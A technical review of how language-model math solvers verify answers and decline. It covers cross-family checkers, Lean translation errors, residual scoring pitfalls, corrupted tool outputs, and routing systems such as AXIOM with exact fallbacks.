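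Lu and colleagues measure the benefit of a check as the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the accuracy of all the solver's answers. If a solver is right 30% of the time and 89% of its accepted answers are right, the gain is 59 percentage points. On average, models gained least from checking their own answers and most when a model from another family checked them.

One reason may be that newer models already check their work as they write. Lu and colleagues looked for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of outputs from the Qwen3 models and 73% from the DeepSeek models, but in 1% to 2% from the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 models. The errors that remain after a model reviews its answer are mostly ones it failed to detect, and it will probably miss many of them again.

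### A checker from another family

To address this, Alwani and Wang give the problem, but not the solution, to a large language model from a different family. That model writes a short SymPy function that accepts or rejects a proposed answer. The system filters out unreliable functions without an answer key, and requires agreement between functions from more than one model. A simple filter of this kind would test each function with several different numbers on a question that has only one answer, and discard any function that accepted more than one.

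On 498 of the MATH-500 problems, the system accepted 171 answers, and all of them were right. The true error rate among accepted answers could still be as high as 2.1%, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. In a second test, five models from five companies had to agree. They accepted 69 of 175 answers, again without an error.

The record is impressive, but the test favoured the checker. A large model wrote the functions, while the solver, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, was small. A user with access to the larger model could have asked it to solve the problems instead, and might have received more than 171 right answers. *The Self-Verification Cliff* reports that a stronger checker from another family improved the choice among a solver's answers by 3.5 percentage points, while a weaker one made it 2.3 points worse than letting the solver choose. *Variation in Verification* (2025) also reports that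 strong solvers' errors are harder to detect than weak solvers' errors. A perfect record with a small solver may therefore not carry over to the best available model, for which no stronger checker exists.

Changing the kind of check can also reduce the overlap. An ordinary program test compares the output for one input with a known result. A property test checks a rule that must hold for every input, such as that sorting a list never removes an item. *Can LLMs Test Their Own Code?* found that between 2.8% and 15.3% of programs that passed their ordinary tests failed a property test. The programs came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5.1, and the result held when different models wrote the property tests. Similarly, comparing an integral with a known value at one point will miss different mistakes than differentiating it will.

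### Memorized problems

A checker can look more reliable than it is if the solver was trained on the test problems. Alwani and Wang found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce 54.6% of MATH-500 word for word. Memorization particularly affects scores based on agreement among repeated attempts, because a model that has memorized an answer will produce it every time. The memorized answer is usually right, so agreement appears to predict correctness well.

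Suppose a solver has memorized 273 of 500 problems and always answers those correctly. On the other 227, its attempts agree on 100 answers, of which 30 are wrong. The measured selective risk is $30/373$, or about 8%. On new problems, where memory can't help, the same cut-off would give a risk of 30%, almost four times as high.

*VAR-MATH* (2025) tests for memorization by changing the details of published problems and giving the same model several versions. On problems from a 2023 American contest, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score fell by 38.5% when the problems changed, while the score of Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, a model of the same size, fell by 2.6%. Changing the numbers should make little difference to a solver that understands the method, so a large fall suggests that the original score came partly from memory.

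Alwani and Wang also tested their checker on contests held after the solver's training data ended, including a set of 125 problems. Coverage fell from 34.3% to between 3% and 12%, and the accepted answers were still right. They consider lower coverage the correct response to unfamiliar problems. But even 12% of 125 is only 15 answers, and 15 answers with no errors are compatible with an error rate of up to 18% at 95% confidence.

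Coverage may have fallen because the new problems are harder, so the solver produced fewer right answers for the checks to accept. The models that wrote the checks may also have memorized parts of MATH-500, so some functions may have compared the solver's answer with a remembered one, which wouldn't help on new problems. On the new contests, a trained scoring model called Skywork-o1-Open-PRM did as well as the cross-family checker at the same coverage, so a separately written check isn't the only way to filter answers to unfamiliar problems.

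### A correct proof of the wrong statement

A checker with no access to the solution can still translate the problem incorrectly. Suppose a question asks how many ways five people can sit round a table, counting rotations as the same arrangement. The answer is $4! = 24$, but a solver answers 120. If a program translates this claim into Lean as $5! = 120$, the kernel will accept a proof because the equation is true, even though $5!$ counts rotations as different arrangements.

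Some mistranslations are harder to see. In Lean, $7/2 = 3$ is true if 7 and 2 are natural numbers, because Lean rounds down when it divides natural numbers. A translator that chooses the wrong type of number can therefore make a wrong answer provable.

Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning*. They sampled several solutions to each MATH-500 problem, grouped equal answers such as $1/2$ and $0.5$, translated the question with each answer into Lean, and searched for proofs. With a 7-billion-parameter translator, Lean proved at least one answer for only 28% of the problems. The researchers read the proofs and judged only about 43% faithful to the original problem, so only about 12% of the problems had a faithful proof.

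The unfaithful statements were either true but irrelevant or trivial identities of the form $X = X$. A trivial identity is especially dangerous because it can "prove" any answer. A translator that turned the round-table claim into $120 = 120$ would also turn an answer of 24 into $24 = 24$, or an answer of 7 into $7 = 7$.

A proved answer was right 96% of the time when the proofs covered most of the solver's attempts, but only 20% of the time when they covered few. Suppose 20 of 32 attempts give $1/2$, 8 give $3/4$ and 4 give 1. If Lean proves only $3/4$, the proof covers 8 of the 32 attempts, or 25%. The unproved answer $1/2$ has 12 more attempts behind it, so a mistranslation of $3/4$ is more plausible than 20 wrong attempts. If Lean proves only $1/2$, the proof covers 62.5% of the attempts, and the proved answer is also the most common one.

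Bourigault and colleagues built a selector, CovCal, that releases a proved answer only if its coverage and its lead are both large enough. It also declines when Lean proves two different answers to the same problem, which usually indicates a translation error. The table compares CovCal with methods that don't use Lean.

| Method | Coverage | Answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer, never declining | 100% | 91.0% |
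| Declining when confidence is low, without Lean | 89.4% | 96.9% |
| CovCal, 7-billion-parameter translator | about 21% | 93.2% |
| CovCal, translator specialized for proofs | about 48% | 98% |

With the weaker translator, the Lean check did worse than the simple confidence filter on both measures. The specialized translator reduced errors to about 2%, but left far more problems unanswered. Out of 1,000 problems, the confidence filter would give about 866 right answers and 28 wrong ones, while CovCal would give about 470 right and 10 wrong. Under the scoring rule used earlier, CovCal is better only if a wrong answer loses more than about 22 points.

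The comparison probably overstates how well the confidence filter works, though. The solver was a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and if it too had memorized much of MATH-500, its confidence would be less reliable on new problems. The translator doesn't benefit from the solver's memorization, but the problems might have been in its own training data.

Bourigault and colleagues also show why Lean alone can't determine which answer is right. Suppose it proves one answer and leaves a different one unresolved. This could happen if the first answer is right, but also if its translation is wrong and the second answer is right. Only information from outside the proofs, such as agreement among attempts or a comparison with the original wording, can distinguish these cases.

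Small cases are one source of such information. For three people at a round table, anyone can list the arrangements and find two. The mistranslated formula gives $3! = 6$, so a reader can see that it is wrong without knowing the answer for five people.

### Small residuals and large errors

Some solvers look for a formula that nearly satisfies an equation. Panju and Ghodsi (2021), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Method for Solving Differential and Functional Equations*, score a candidate formula $f$ by

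$$\text{Err} = L_1(f) + \lambda L_2(f).$$

$L_1$ is the average squared residual at randomly chosen points, where the residual is the difference between the two sides of the equation. $L_2$ is the squared error in the required starting values, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of $L_2$. The program returns the formula with the lowest score it found, whether or not an exact solution exists. Panju and Ghodsi count this as a strength, because an approximate formula can show the shape of a solution that nobody can write down. Returning the lowest-scoring formula leads to a silent error when a user assumes that a low score means a small error.

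Consider the equation

$$y' = 10(y - \cos x) - \sin x, \qquad y(0) = 1.$$

Its solution is $\cos x$. The candidate $\cos x + 0.0001\,e^{10x}$ also satisfies the differential equation exactly and misses the starting value by only 0.0001. But the extra term grows quickly, as in Knapp and Wagon's example. At $x = 1$, $e^{10x}$ is about 22,026, so the candidate is off by about 2.2, giving 2.74 instead of 0.54.

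The candidate $\cos x + 0.001x$ has the right starting value but doesn't satisfy the equation exactly. The table compares the two for $x$ between 0 and 1, with $\lambda = 1$.

| Candidate | Score (lower is better) | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| $\cos x + 0.0001\,e^{10x}$ | 0.00000001 | 2.2 |
| $\cos x + 0.001x$ | 0.000024 | 0.001 |

The first candidate's score is about 2,400 times better than the second's, but its maximum error is about 2,200 times larger. A solver or checker that ranked the two by this score would choose the wrong one.

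The difference comes from how the equation treats errors. If $e(x)$ is the candidate's error and $r(x)$ its residual, then subtracting the equation for the true solution gives $e' = 10e + r$. Any error present at the start therefore grows like $e^{10x}$, and each residual adds a new error that grows in the same way. If the residual never exceeds $R$ in size, then

$$|e(x)| \le |e(0)|\,e^{10x} + \frac{R}{10}\left(e^{10x} - 1\right).$$

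Even a candidate with no residual must match the starting value to within 0.00000045 to guarantee an error below 0.01 at $x=1$. If the 10 in the equation were $-10$, the initial error of 0.0001 would shrink to less than 0.00000001 by that point. A single tolerance can't suit both equations, so the designer has to derive each tolerance from the equation and the error the user can accept.

The bound never understates the error, but it can greatly overstate it. For $\cos x + 0.001x$, the bound is about 20, while the real error is 0.001. A checker that relied on this bound would leave this good approximation undecided.

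Garmaev, Sharma and Fink (2026) use a similar score in *A Data-Free Symbolic Regression Approach for Solving Equations* and draw 256 new points in each round of training. They state that someone must still check separately that the final formula is exact, by substituting it into the equation and its conditions. Their program rounds the final formula's coefficients to five decimal places. In the example above, a rounding error of 0.000005 in the starting value would grow to about 0.11 by $x=1$. Exact substitution would rule out the bad candidate because its value at 0 is 1.0001 and the problem requires 1.

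A tolerance can also let a wrong answer through when a program compares an answer with a known number. A program that accepts relative errors up to one part in 10,000 rejects 101 when the correct answer is 100, but accepts 20,001 when the correct answer is 20,000. In a counting problem, both are wrong. The program should compare whole numbers exactly and use the tolerance only for decimals.

### When the tool is wrong

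A checker also depends on the software that runs it. In 2014 Antonio Durán, Mario Pérez and Juan Luis Varona reported that Mathematica had miscalculated the determinants of some matrices of whole numbers. (A determinant is a single number computed from the entries of a square matrix.) Evaluating the same determinant twice could give different results.

Repeating that calculation reveals that something is wrong, but not which value is right, if either is. A bug that produced the same wrong value each time would survive any number of repetitions. A different calculation can catch both kinds of error. For example,

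$$\det\begin{pmatrix} 17 & 4 \\ 3 & 9 \end{pmatrix} = 17 \times 9 - 4 \times 3 = 141.$$

Replacing every entry by its remainder after division by 7 gives a matrix with rows (3, 4) and (3, 2). Its determinant is $-6$, and both $-6$ and 141 have remainder 1 after division by 7. If the software had returned 151, the remainder would have been 4 and the check would have rejected it. A wrong value passes only if it differs from the right one by a multiple of 7, and using a large, randomly chosen prime instead of 7 makes this unlikely. Remainders also keep the numbers small, which may avoid a bug that affects only large ones.

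Language models often treat the output of such software as reliable evidence. In *When Tools Lie*, Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026) tested what happens when that output is wrong. They gave 31 problems in arithmetic, algebra, number theory and calculus to Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, both of which could call mathematical tools. In half the trials, a hidden program replaced one tool result with a plausible wrong one.

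They compared four arrangements. In the first, the model had no special instruction to check. In the second, it had to reconsider every answer before submitting it. In the third, it could choose to call a fresh copy of itself that saw only the problem and the disputed result. In the fourth, it could choose to call a tool that tested the result by a different mathematical method. The table gives the right answers in trials with a corrupted result. The last column counts trials in which the model checked the result in any way, including by its own calculation.

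| Arrangement | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 5 | Trials with a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction to check | 21 of 29 (72%) | 22 of 27 (81%) | not reported |
| Compulsory second look | 28 of 28 (100%) | 27 of 27 (100%) | 50 of 55 |
| Optional fresh copy | 23 of 29 (79%) | 20 of 25 (80%) | 37 of 54 |
| Optional different method | 23 of 29 (79%) | 22 of 26 (85%) | 41 of 55 |

When the tools worked, both models got every graded problem right without being told to check, so the lost accuracy came from the corrupted results. The optional checkers helped little because the models usually didn't call them. They used the fresh copy in 7 of 54 trials and the different method in 19 of 55, and otherwise relied on their own calculations or didn't check at all. Across all these trials, the final answer was right in 76 of the 78 where the model checked in any way, but in 12 of the 31 where it didn't.

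In one trial, the tool gave the integral of $4x^2$ from 1 to 3 as $156/5$, or 31.2. The correct value is $104/3$, about 34.7. Haiku submitted the wrong value when it had no instruction to check, and also when it could have asked a fresh copy. When it had to take a second look, it differentiated the antiderivative $\tfrac43x^3$, recalculated the value at both limits and corrected the answer.

Checking worked much better here than when models reviewed their own answers in the experiments on confidence scores, probably because the mistake came from the tool, not the model. The model's own calculation wasn't prone to repeat the tool's error, so the two sources were close to independent. Compulsory checking also did little harm when the tool was right. Each model treated a correct result as suspect in one of 31 uncorrupted trials, but its final answers were no less accurate.

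These results show that checking matters, but not which kind of check is best. Models chose when to use the optional checkers and may have done so mainly when the error was obvious. Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi suggest a fairer comparison in which every trial uses the checker. Their problems were also easy enough for the models to solve without tools, so the perfect score may not carry over to calculations that need them.

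The corruption was also temporary. In 11 of the 55 trials that required a second look, the model just repeated the same call and received the correct result. If the bug had been permanent, the repeated call would have confirmed the error.

A tool can also compute correctly on the wrong input. Morgensztern, Fierro Cota and Mininno (2026) warn of this in *Solver Agent*, which describes a system for theoretical physics in which separate language models rerun each other's computations. Suppose a solver has to integrate $x^2e^x$ but sends the tool $x\,e^{x^2}$ by mistake. The tool correctly returns $\tfrac12 e^{x^2}$, a second run gives the same result, and differentiating it gives back the expression the tool received. The check can find this error only if it starts from the integrand in the user's original question.

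## How are whole systems built so that declining is the default?

Some designers require their systems to answer every problem. *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* (2026) describes a solver whose instructions require a final answer to every research-level problem. If a question is ambiguous, the language model has to choose the most natural reading, and it can indicate uncertainty only through a confidence score, so the user has to decide which scores to trust.

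Three other designs let a system decline. One sends each problem to an exact routine written for that kind of problem. Another checks a fast solver's answer and keeps an exact solver as a backup. The third returns the solved part of the problem together with the unsolved part.

Suppose a user asks each system for an elementary integral of $x + e^{x^2}$. No such integral exists, because $x$ has an elementary integral and $e^{x^2}$ doesn't.

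### Exact routines for recognized problems

Bruno (2026), in *AXIOM*, a preprint by an independent researcher, describes a system with three stages:

1. A router compares the wording of the problem with a list of text patterns, one for each kind of problem.
2. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, rewrites the problem in a fixed format for that kind. It doesn't solve anything.
3. An exact routine reads the rewritten problem and computes the answer with SymPy.

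Each pattern has its own instructions for the language model and its own routine, and together they form a route. Any stage can decline. The router declines if no pattern matches, the model can reply "UNKNOWN", and the routine declines if it can't derive an answer.

Bruno's published results don't cover calculus, but a route for integrals could work the same way. The router would recognize the request, and the model would rewrite it as "x + exp(x**2)". SymPy would return $x^2/2 + \tfrac{\sqrt{\pi}}{2}\,\mathrm{erfi}(x)$, where erfi is a close relative of the error function. If the routine accepted only listed elementary functions, it would decline because erfi is not on the list.

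This design protects the user when the model miscalculates, but not when it misreads the question. If a question asks for the chance of rolling at least 4 with a die and the model writes "greater than 4", the routine will correctly compute 1/3 for that condition, but the answer to the original question is 1/2. As with a mistranslation into Lean, the exact part of the system can't detect the error.

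### An unrecognized case must lead to a refusal

AXIOM's public version once answered a similar question wrongly. A user asked for the probability of rolling more than 4 with a fair die, which is 2/6, or 1/3. The language model correctly labeled the condition "greater_than_4", but the routine had no instructions for that type of condition, so it kept its default count of 0 matching outcomes and answered 0.

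The default was dangerous because 0 is a valid probability, so nothing in the answer showed that the routine had skipped the calculation. Bruno fixed this by listing the conditions the routine can handle and making it decline all others. In general, a program should never return a default value for a case it doesn't recognize.

*Neurosymbolic Routing for Reliable Reasoning on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (2026) applies the same rule to arithmetic. Its calculator accepts only numbers combined with operators from a fixed list.

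The rule reduces coverage somewhat, since a routine that recognizes "greater than" may decline "exceeds". It also can't catch a mistake in a case the routine recognizes. If the programmer had counted 4 itself as greater than 4, the routine would have returned 1/2.

### How good are AXIOM's results?

Bruno reports results for four of the seven subjects in the MATH collection. The table compares AXIOM with the same language model solving the problems by itself.

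| Subject | Problems | AXIOM right | AXIOM declined | Model alone, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 1,187 | 1,165 (98.1%) | 22 | 86.6% |
| Number theory | 540 | 515 (95.4%) | 25 | 73.3% |
| Counting and probability | 474 | 433 (91.4%) | 41 | 66.7% |
| Precalculus | 546 | 479 (87.7%) | 67 | 49.5% |
| Total | 2,747 | 2,592 (94.4%) | 155 | |

According to these figures, AXIOM gave no wrong answers. Zero errors in 2,592 answers to new problems would put its error rate below about 0.12% at 95% confidence.

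But the problems weren't new, because Bruno added routes after studying problems from the same benchmark and replayed stored benchmark results before each change. He reports more than 3,100 routes in some places and more than 1,600 in others. Even with the lower number, there are fewer than two test problems per route on average, although some routes serve other subjects. A programmer who has seen a problem can write a routine that solves it, so the results mainly measure how well AXIOM handles problems its designer knew. A fair test would freeze the routes and then use problems written later.

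The choice of subjects also helps the table's results, because the table covers only subjects that met Bruno's minimum standard. He puts coverage at about 32% in geometry, where many problems need a diagram, and the share of right answers in intermediate algebra at 22% to 30%.

Some of Bruno's numbers contradict each other. He reports in his results that 100% of AXIOM's answers are right, but in his conclusion he puts the figure at 95% to 98%, which would mean roughly 50 to 130 wrong answers. He also gives AXIOM's lead in precalculus as both 38.2 and 20.8 percentage points. The lower figures may come from an earlier version. If so, AXIOM once solved about 70% of the precalculus problems, and later routes raised this to 88% on the same test.

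The algebra comparison also needs a correction. Bruno counts 159 wrong answers for the model alone and treats all of them as answers a user would have received. By his own figures, the model gave 1,146 answers and got 1,028 right, which leaves 118 wrong. The other 41 cases apparently contained no answer that the grading program could read. The model's selective risk was therefore 10.3%, still far worse than AXIOM's on these problems.

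Bruno also reports no confident wrong answers among about 30,000 queries to the public version, but the dice error happened in that version. The total includes benchmark runs as well as user questions. The 20,000 problems of a simple arithmetic test and the 2,747 MATH problems would make up about three quarters of it if each problem was run once. Users' own questions usually have no answer key that could reveal an error.

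### A fast solver with an exact one in reserve

A second design lets a learned solver propose an answer and sends the problem to an exact solver if the answer fails a check. If $f$ is the learned solver and $s$ the exact one, the user receives

$$\text{answer} = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if the checker accepts } f(x), \\ s(x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Position*, recommend this design for problems with strict rules, where answers are easy to check and errors have serious consequences. Ordinary code enforces the check, so the outcome doesn't depend on whether a language model calls a tool or has learned when to delegate.

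In the main example, a neural network called AKOrN solved 89.5% of Sudoku puzzles with fewer given digits than those it had trained on. If a checker tested each of the network's answers, an exact solver could handle the 10.5% that failed. The user would never receive a wrong grid, provided that both the checker and the exact solver were correct.

However, the checking procedure that Kong and colleagues print tests only whether every row, column and box contains the digits 1 to 9, not whether the grid keeps the digits given in the puzzle. A network could return the same valid grid for every puzzle and always pass. Comparing the grid with the given digits as well would fix this.

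The design saves time only if the exact solver is slow. Let the network take time $t_f$, the check $t_c$ and the exact solver $t_s$, and let $p$ be the share of answers that pass. Every problem goes through the network and the check, so the expected time is

$$T = t_f + t_c + (1-p)\,t_s.$$

Suppose the network takes $t_f = 1$ second, the check $t_c = 0.5$ seconds and the exact solver $t_s = 30$ seconds. If a fraction $p = 0.8$ of the network's answers pass and the exact solver handles the rest, the average time per problem is $1.5 + 0.2 \times 30 = 7.5$ seconds instead of 30. The combination is faster on average than the exact solver alone whenever $t_s$ exceeds $(t_f+t_c)/p$, which here is about 1.9 seconds. If the rejected problems are also the hardest for the exact solver, the saving will be smaller.

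For Sudoku, using the exact solver alone is faster by this formula. Kong and colleagues give about 10 milliseconds for a neural network and less than a microsecond for the check, while an exact solver needs only about 42 microseconds for the hardest puzzles. The combined system would be more than 200 times slower than the exact solver. Even that understates the gap, because AKOrN needed 4,096 passes per puzzle to reach 89.5%. Kong and colleagues leave the network's time out of their own formula. A network would be useful for reading a puzzle from a photograph, but the checker could then test only the digits the network had read.

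*Repairability of Inexact Solvers in Recursive State Estimation with Machine Learning* (2026) measured this kind of gate with a quantum method for solving small systems of linear equations. Of 60 candidate solutions, 50 passed a test of their residuals in simulation, and 41 of 60 passed on a quantum computer. A verified solver handled the rest. The combination saved no time because the quantum method required much more computation than a standard one.

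In the integration example, the network might output $x^2/2 + e^{x^2}/(2x)$. Differentiation would expose the error, and the exact integrator would then run. It might prove that no elementary integral exists, or it might fail.

Sudoku has a complete fallback in systematic search, which must end because there are only finitely many ways to fill a grid. Integration has no such fallback, since even FriCAS lacks parts of the Risch algorithm and no program can always tell whether an expression equals zero. SciML's *Symbolic Integrals* describes a Julia package that tries the Risch algorithm first and then more than 3,400 integration rules, with no guarantee that they cover every solvable problem. Some narrower classes of integrands, such as ratios of polynomials with rational coefficients, do have complete methods.

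A system for general integrals has to decline when both the network and the exact solver fail. If 80% of the network's answers pass the check and the exact solver handles 60% of the remaining problems, coverage is $0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.6 = 92\%$, and the system declines the other 8%.

### Returning a partial answer

A solver can also decline only part of a problem. SymbolicNumericIntegration.jl, another Julia package, builds an integral from a list of candidate terms. Iravanian, Martensen and colleagues (2022), in *Symbolic-Numeric Integration of Univariate Expressions Based on Sparse Regression*, explain the method with $x \sin x$. The program guesses that the integral has the form

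$$q_1 x + q_2 \sin x + q_3 \cos x + q_4\, x\sin x + q_5\, x\cos x,$$

then chooses the coefficients so that the derivative matches $x \sin x$. It evaluates both sides at random points, which turns the problem into a set of linear equations, and looks for a solution with few terms. Here $q_2 = 1$, $q_5 = -1$ and the others are 0, so the integral is $\sin x - x\cos x$. (The paper prints $\cos x - x\cos x$, a slip that differentiation exposes: at $x=0$ the derivative is $-1$, while $x\sin x$ is 0.)

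If the derivative doesn't match, the program tries a longer list of terms, and after a set number of lists it returns no answer. The method solves $\sin x/(1+2\cos x)$ but failed on the simpler-looking $1/(1+2\cos x)$, because its list lacked the necessary terms.

According to its manual, SciML's *SymbolicNumericIntegration.jl* returns the solved integral $S$, the unsolved part $U$ of the integrand, and a number for the remaining error. For $x + e^{x^2}$, the intended result is $S = x^2/2$ and $U = e^{x^2}$, with an error of 0.

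This can be more useful than a refusal. Let $r = f - S' - U$ be whatever is left of the integrand $f$ after subtracting both parts. On an interval where these functions are continuous,

$$\int_a^b f\,dx = S(b) - S(a) + \int_a^b U\,dx + \int_a^b r\,dx.$$

For the area between 1 and 2, the solved part gives 1.5, and the user can integrate $e^{x^2}$ numerically to get the remaining 14.99, for a total of 16.49. If the residual $r$ never exceeds $R$ in size, ignoring it changes the area between $a$ and $b$ by at most $R(b-a)$. A small residual can't grow into a large error here, as it can in a differential equation. But the package tests the residual only at sample points, so its error figure isn't a guaranteed bound on the residual between those points.

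The user also can't conclude that the unsolved part has no elementary integral. By default, the package integrates a sum term by term, which can fail on a solvable integrand such as $2x^2e^{x^2} + e^{x^2}$. An option makes the package integrate the whole expression at once.

Even the solved part may be wrong. In *Symbolic-Numeric Integration*, a Usenet thread that Luschny (2022) started, Nasser Abbasi tested the package on

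$$\frac{1}{(1-2x)^3(2+3x)^3(3+5x)^2}.$$

He ran it with 100 different seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices. The solved part was 0 in 73 runs and different every time in the other 27. In four runs, it was just a multiple of $\log(x-\tfrac12)$, with coefficients of $-0.0163$, $-771.8$, $-0.0091$ and $-105{,}277.6$. The correct integral contains this logarithm with a coefficient of about $-0.0011$, so none of the four was a correct part of the answer.

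Abbasi printed only the solved part in those 100 runs, so any warnings in the other two parts were lost. In an earlier run he had printed all three. The solved part $S$ was 0, so the unsolved part $U$ should have equalled the integrand, but at $x=0$ $U$ is about $-181$ and the integrand is $1/72$. The package did report an infinite error, which would have warned anyone who looked. A user can catch such failures by checking at a few points whether $S' + U$ equals the integrand.

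Richard Fateman, a computer algebra researcher, objected in the same thread that an unlucky random choice may make an algorithm fail but must never make it return a wrong answer. Jeff Barnett suggested running each problem with many random seeds and reporting how often the package solved it correctly. Abbasi estimated that this would take about a year for his 12,500 test integrals. The package has changed since 2022, but SciML still warns that it can be unreliable in easy cases.

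The package now has a setting that makes it return either a complete integral or nothing, and SciML plans to make this the default. This protects users who read only the first part of the output, but in the example they would lose the correct $x^2/2$.

### Choosing between the designs

| | Exact routines | Fast solver with a fallback | Partial answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Only kinds of problem that have a route | Whatever either solver can answer | Complete answers, plus some useful parts |
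| Main source of silent errors | The model misreads the question | The checker accepts a wrong answer | The user relies on a wrong or incomplete part |
| Upkeep | A new route for each kind of problem | One checker and two solvers | Rules for generating candidate terms |
| Speed | About 0.6 seconds per MATH problem | Depends on how often the fallback runs | About 70 seconds when it failed on Abbasi's integral |

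Exact routines suit a service that repeatedly receives the same kinds of question. A fallback makes more sense for varied problems that are slow to solve but quick to check, such as many integrals. Partial answers suit people who will inspect the output, but they are risky in a program that passes results on automatically.

Coverage figures depend on which problems the tester includes. Iravanian and colleagues report that their package solved 136 of 262 integrals from a textbook by Timofeev, or 52%. A commenter in the Usenet thread pointed out that the full collection has 705 integrals, which lowers the share to 19%. At the time, the package accepted only integrands with one variable and numerical coefficients, which may explain the omissions.

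The speed comparison for AXIOM is also uncertain. Bruno reports that AXIOM was 24 times faster on algebra than the model alone and says both used the same hardware, but elsewhere he attributes the same AXIOM times to a commercial hosting service. AXIOM should still be faster on equal hardware, because its model writes about 30 to 50 tokens per problem instead of 500 to 1,500.

### Using refusals to extend coverage

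Designers can use refusals to decide what to add next if the system records why it declined. AXIOM's log separates problems that matched no route, problems that the language model couldn't rewrite, and problems that the routine couldn't solve. Older error messages from FriCAS and its relatives were more specific. Both $\sqrt{1-\log(\sin^2 x)}$ and $\sqrt{\sin(1/x)}$ produced the message "implementation incomplete (constant residues)". A designer who grouped refusals by message would see that the same missing feature might have caused both.

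While writing the paper, Bruno used AXIOM's log to add three routes, one for matrix arithmetic and two for different kinds of problems about piecewise functions. These routes solved about 17 problems that the system had declined. A system that falls back on an exact solver when its network fails can also learn from its log, because each problem the solver then solves becomes a new training example with a known answer.

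Each addition can also break something that worked, such as when a new text pattern matches problems that belong to an older route. Before every change, Bruno runs stored problems through the new router and looks for any that AXIOM used to get right and would now get wrong or decline. He reports no such losses in more than 250 changes. Stored answers can serve the same purpose for integrators. For example, SciML (2025) tests its SymbolicIntegration.jl package on 27,585 solved integrals.

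Bruno's test misses the damage done when refusals become wrong answers. Suppose a new route answers 20 problems that the system used to decline, 15 correctly and 5 wrongly. The test detects no damage because no right answer has been lost. If a right answer earns 1 point and a refusal earns 0, the change gains 10 points when the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, but loses 30 when the penalty is 9. The test should therefore also count these new wrong answers.

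When Bruno opens a new subject, he at first accepts routes whose answers are right only 40% to 50% of the time, and aims for 70% to 80% later. His reason is that a model given too many examples of refusal declines almost everything, which leaves him little to learn from. This is sensible during development, but users shouldn't receive those answers. Even with a penalty of only 1 for a wrong answer, answers that are right 45% of the time score lower on average than refusals.

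Silent errors also don't appear in a refusal log. AXIOM's records would have listed the dice question as answered, so nobody searching the refusals would have found it. Finding such errors requires checking a random sample of the released answers.
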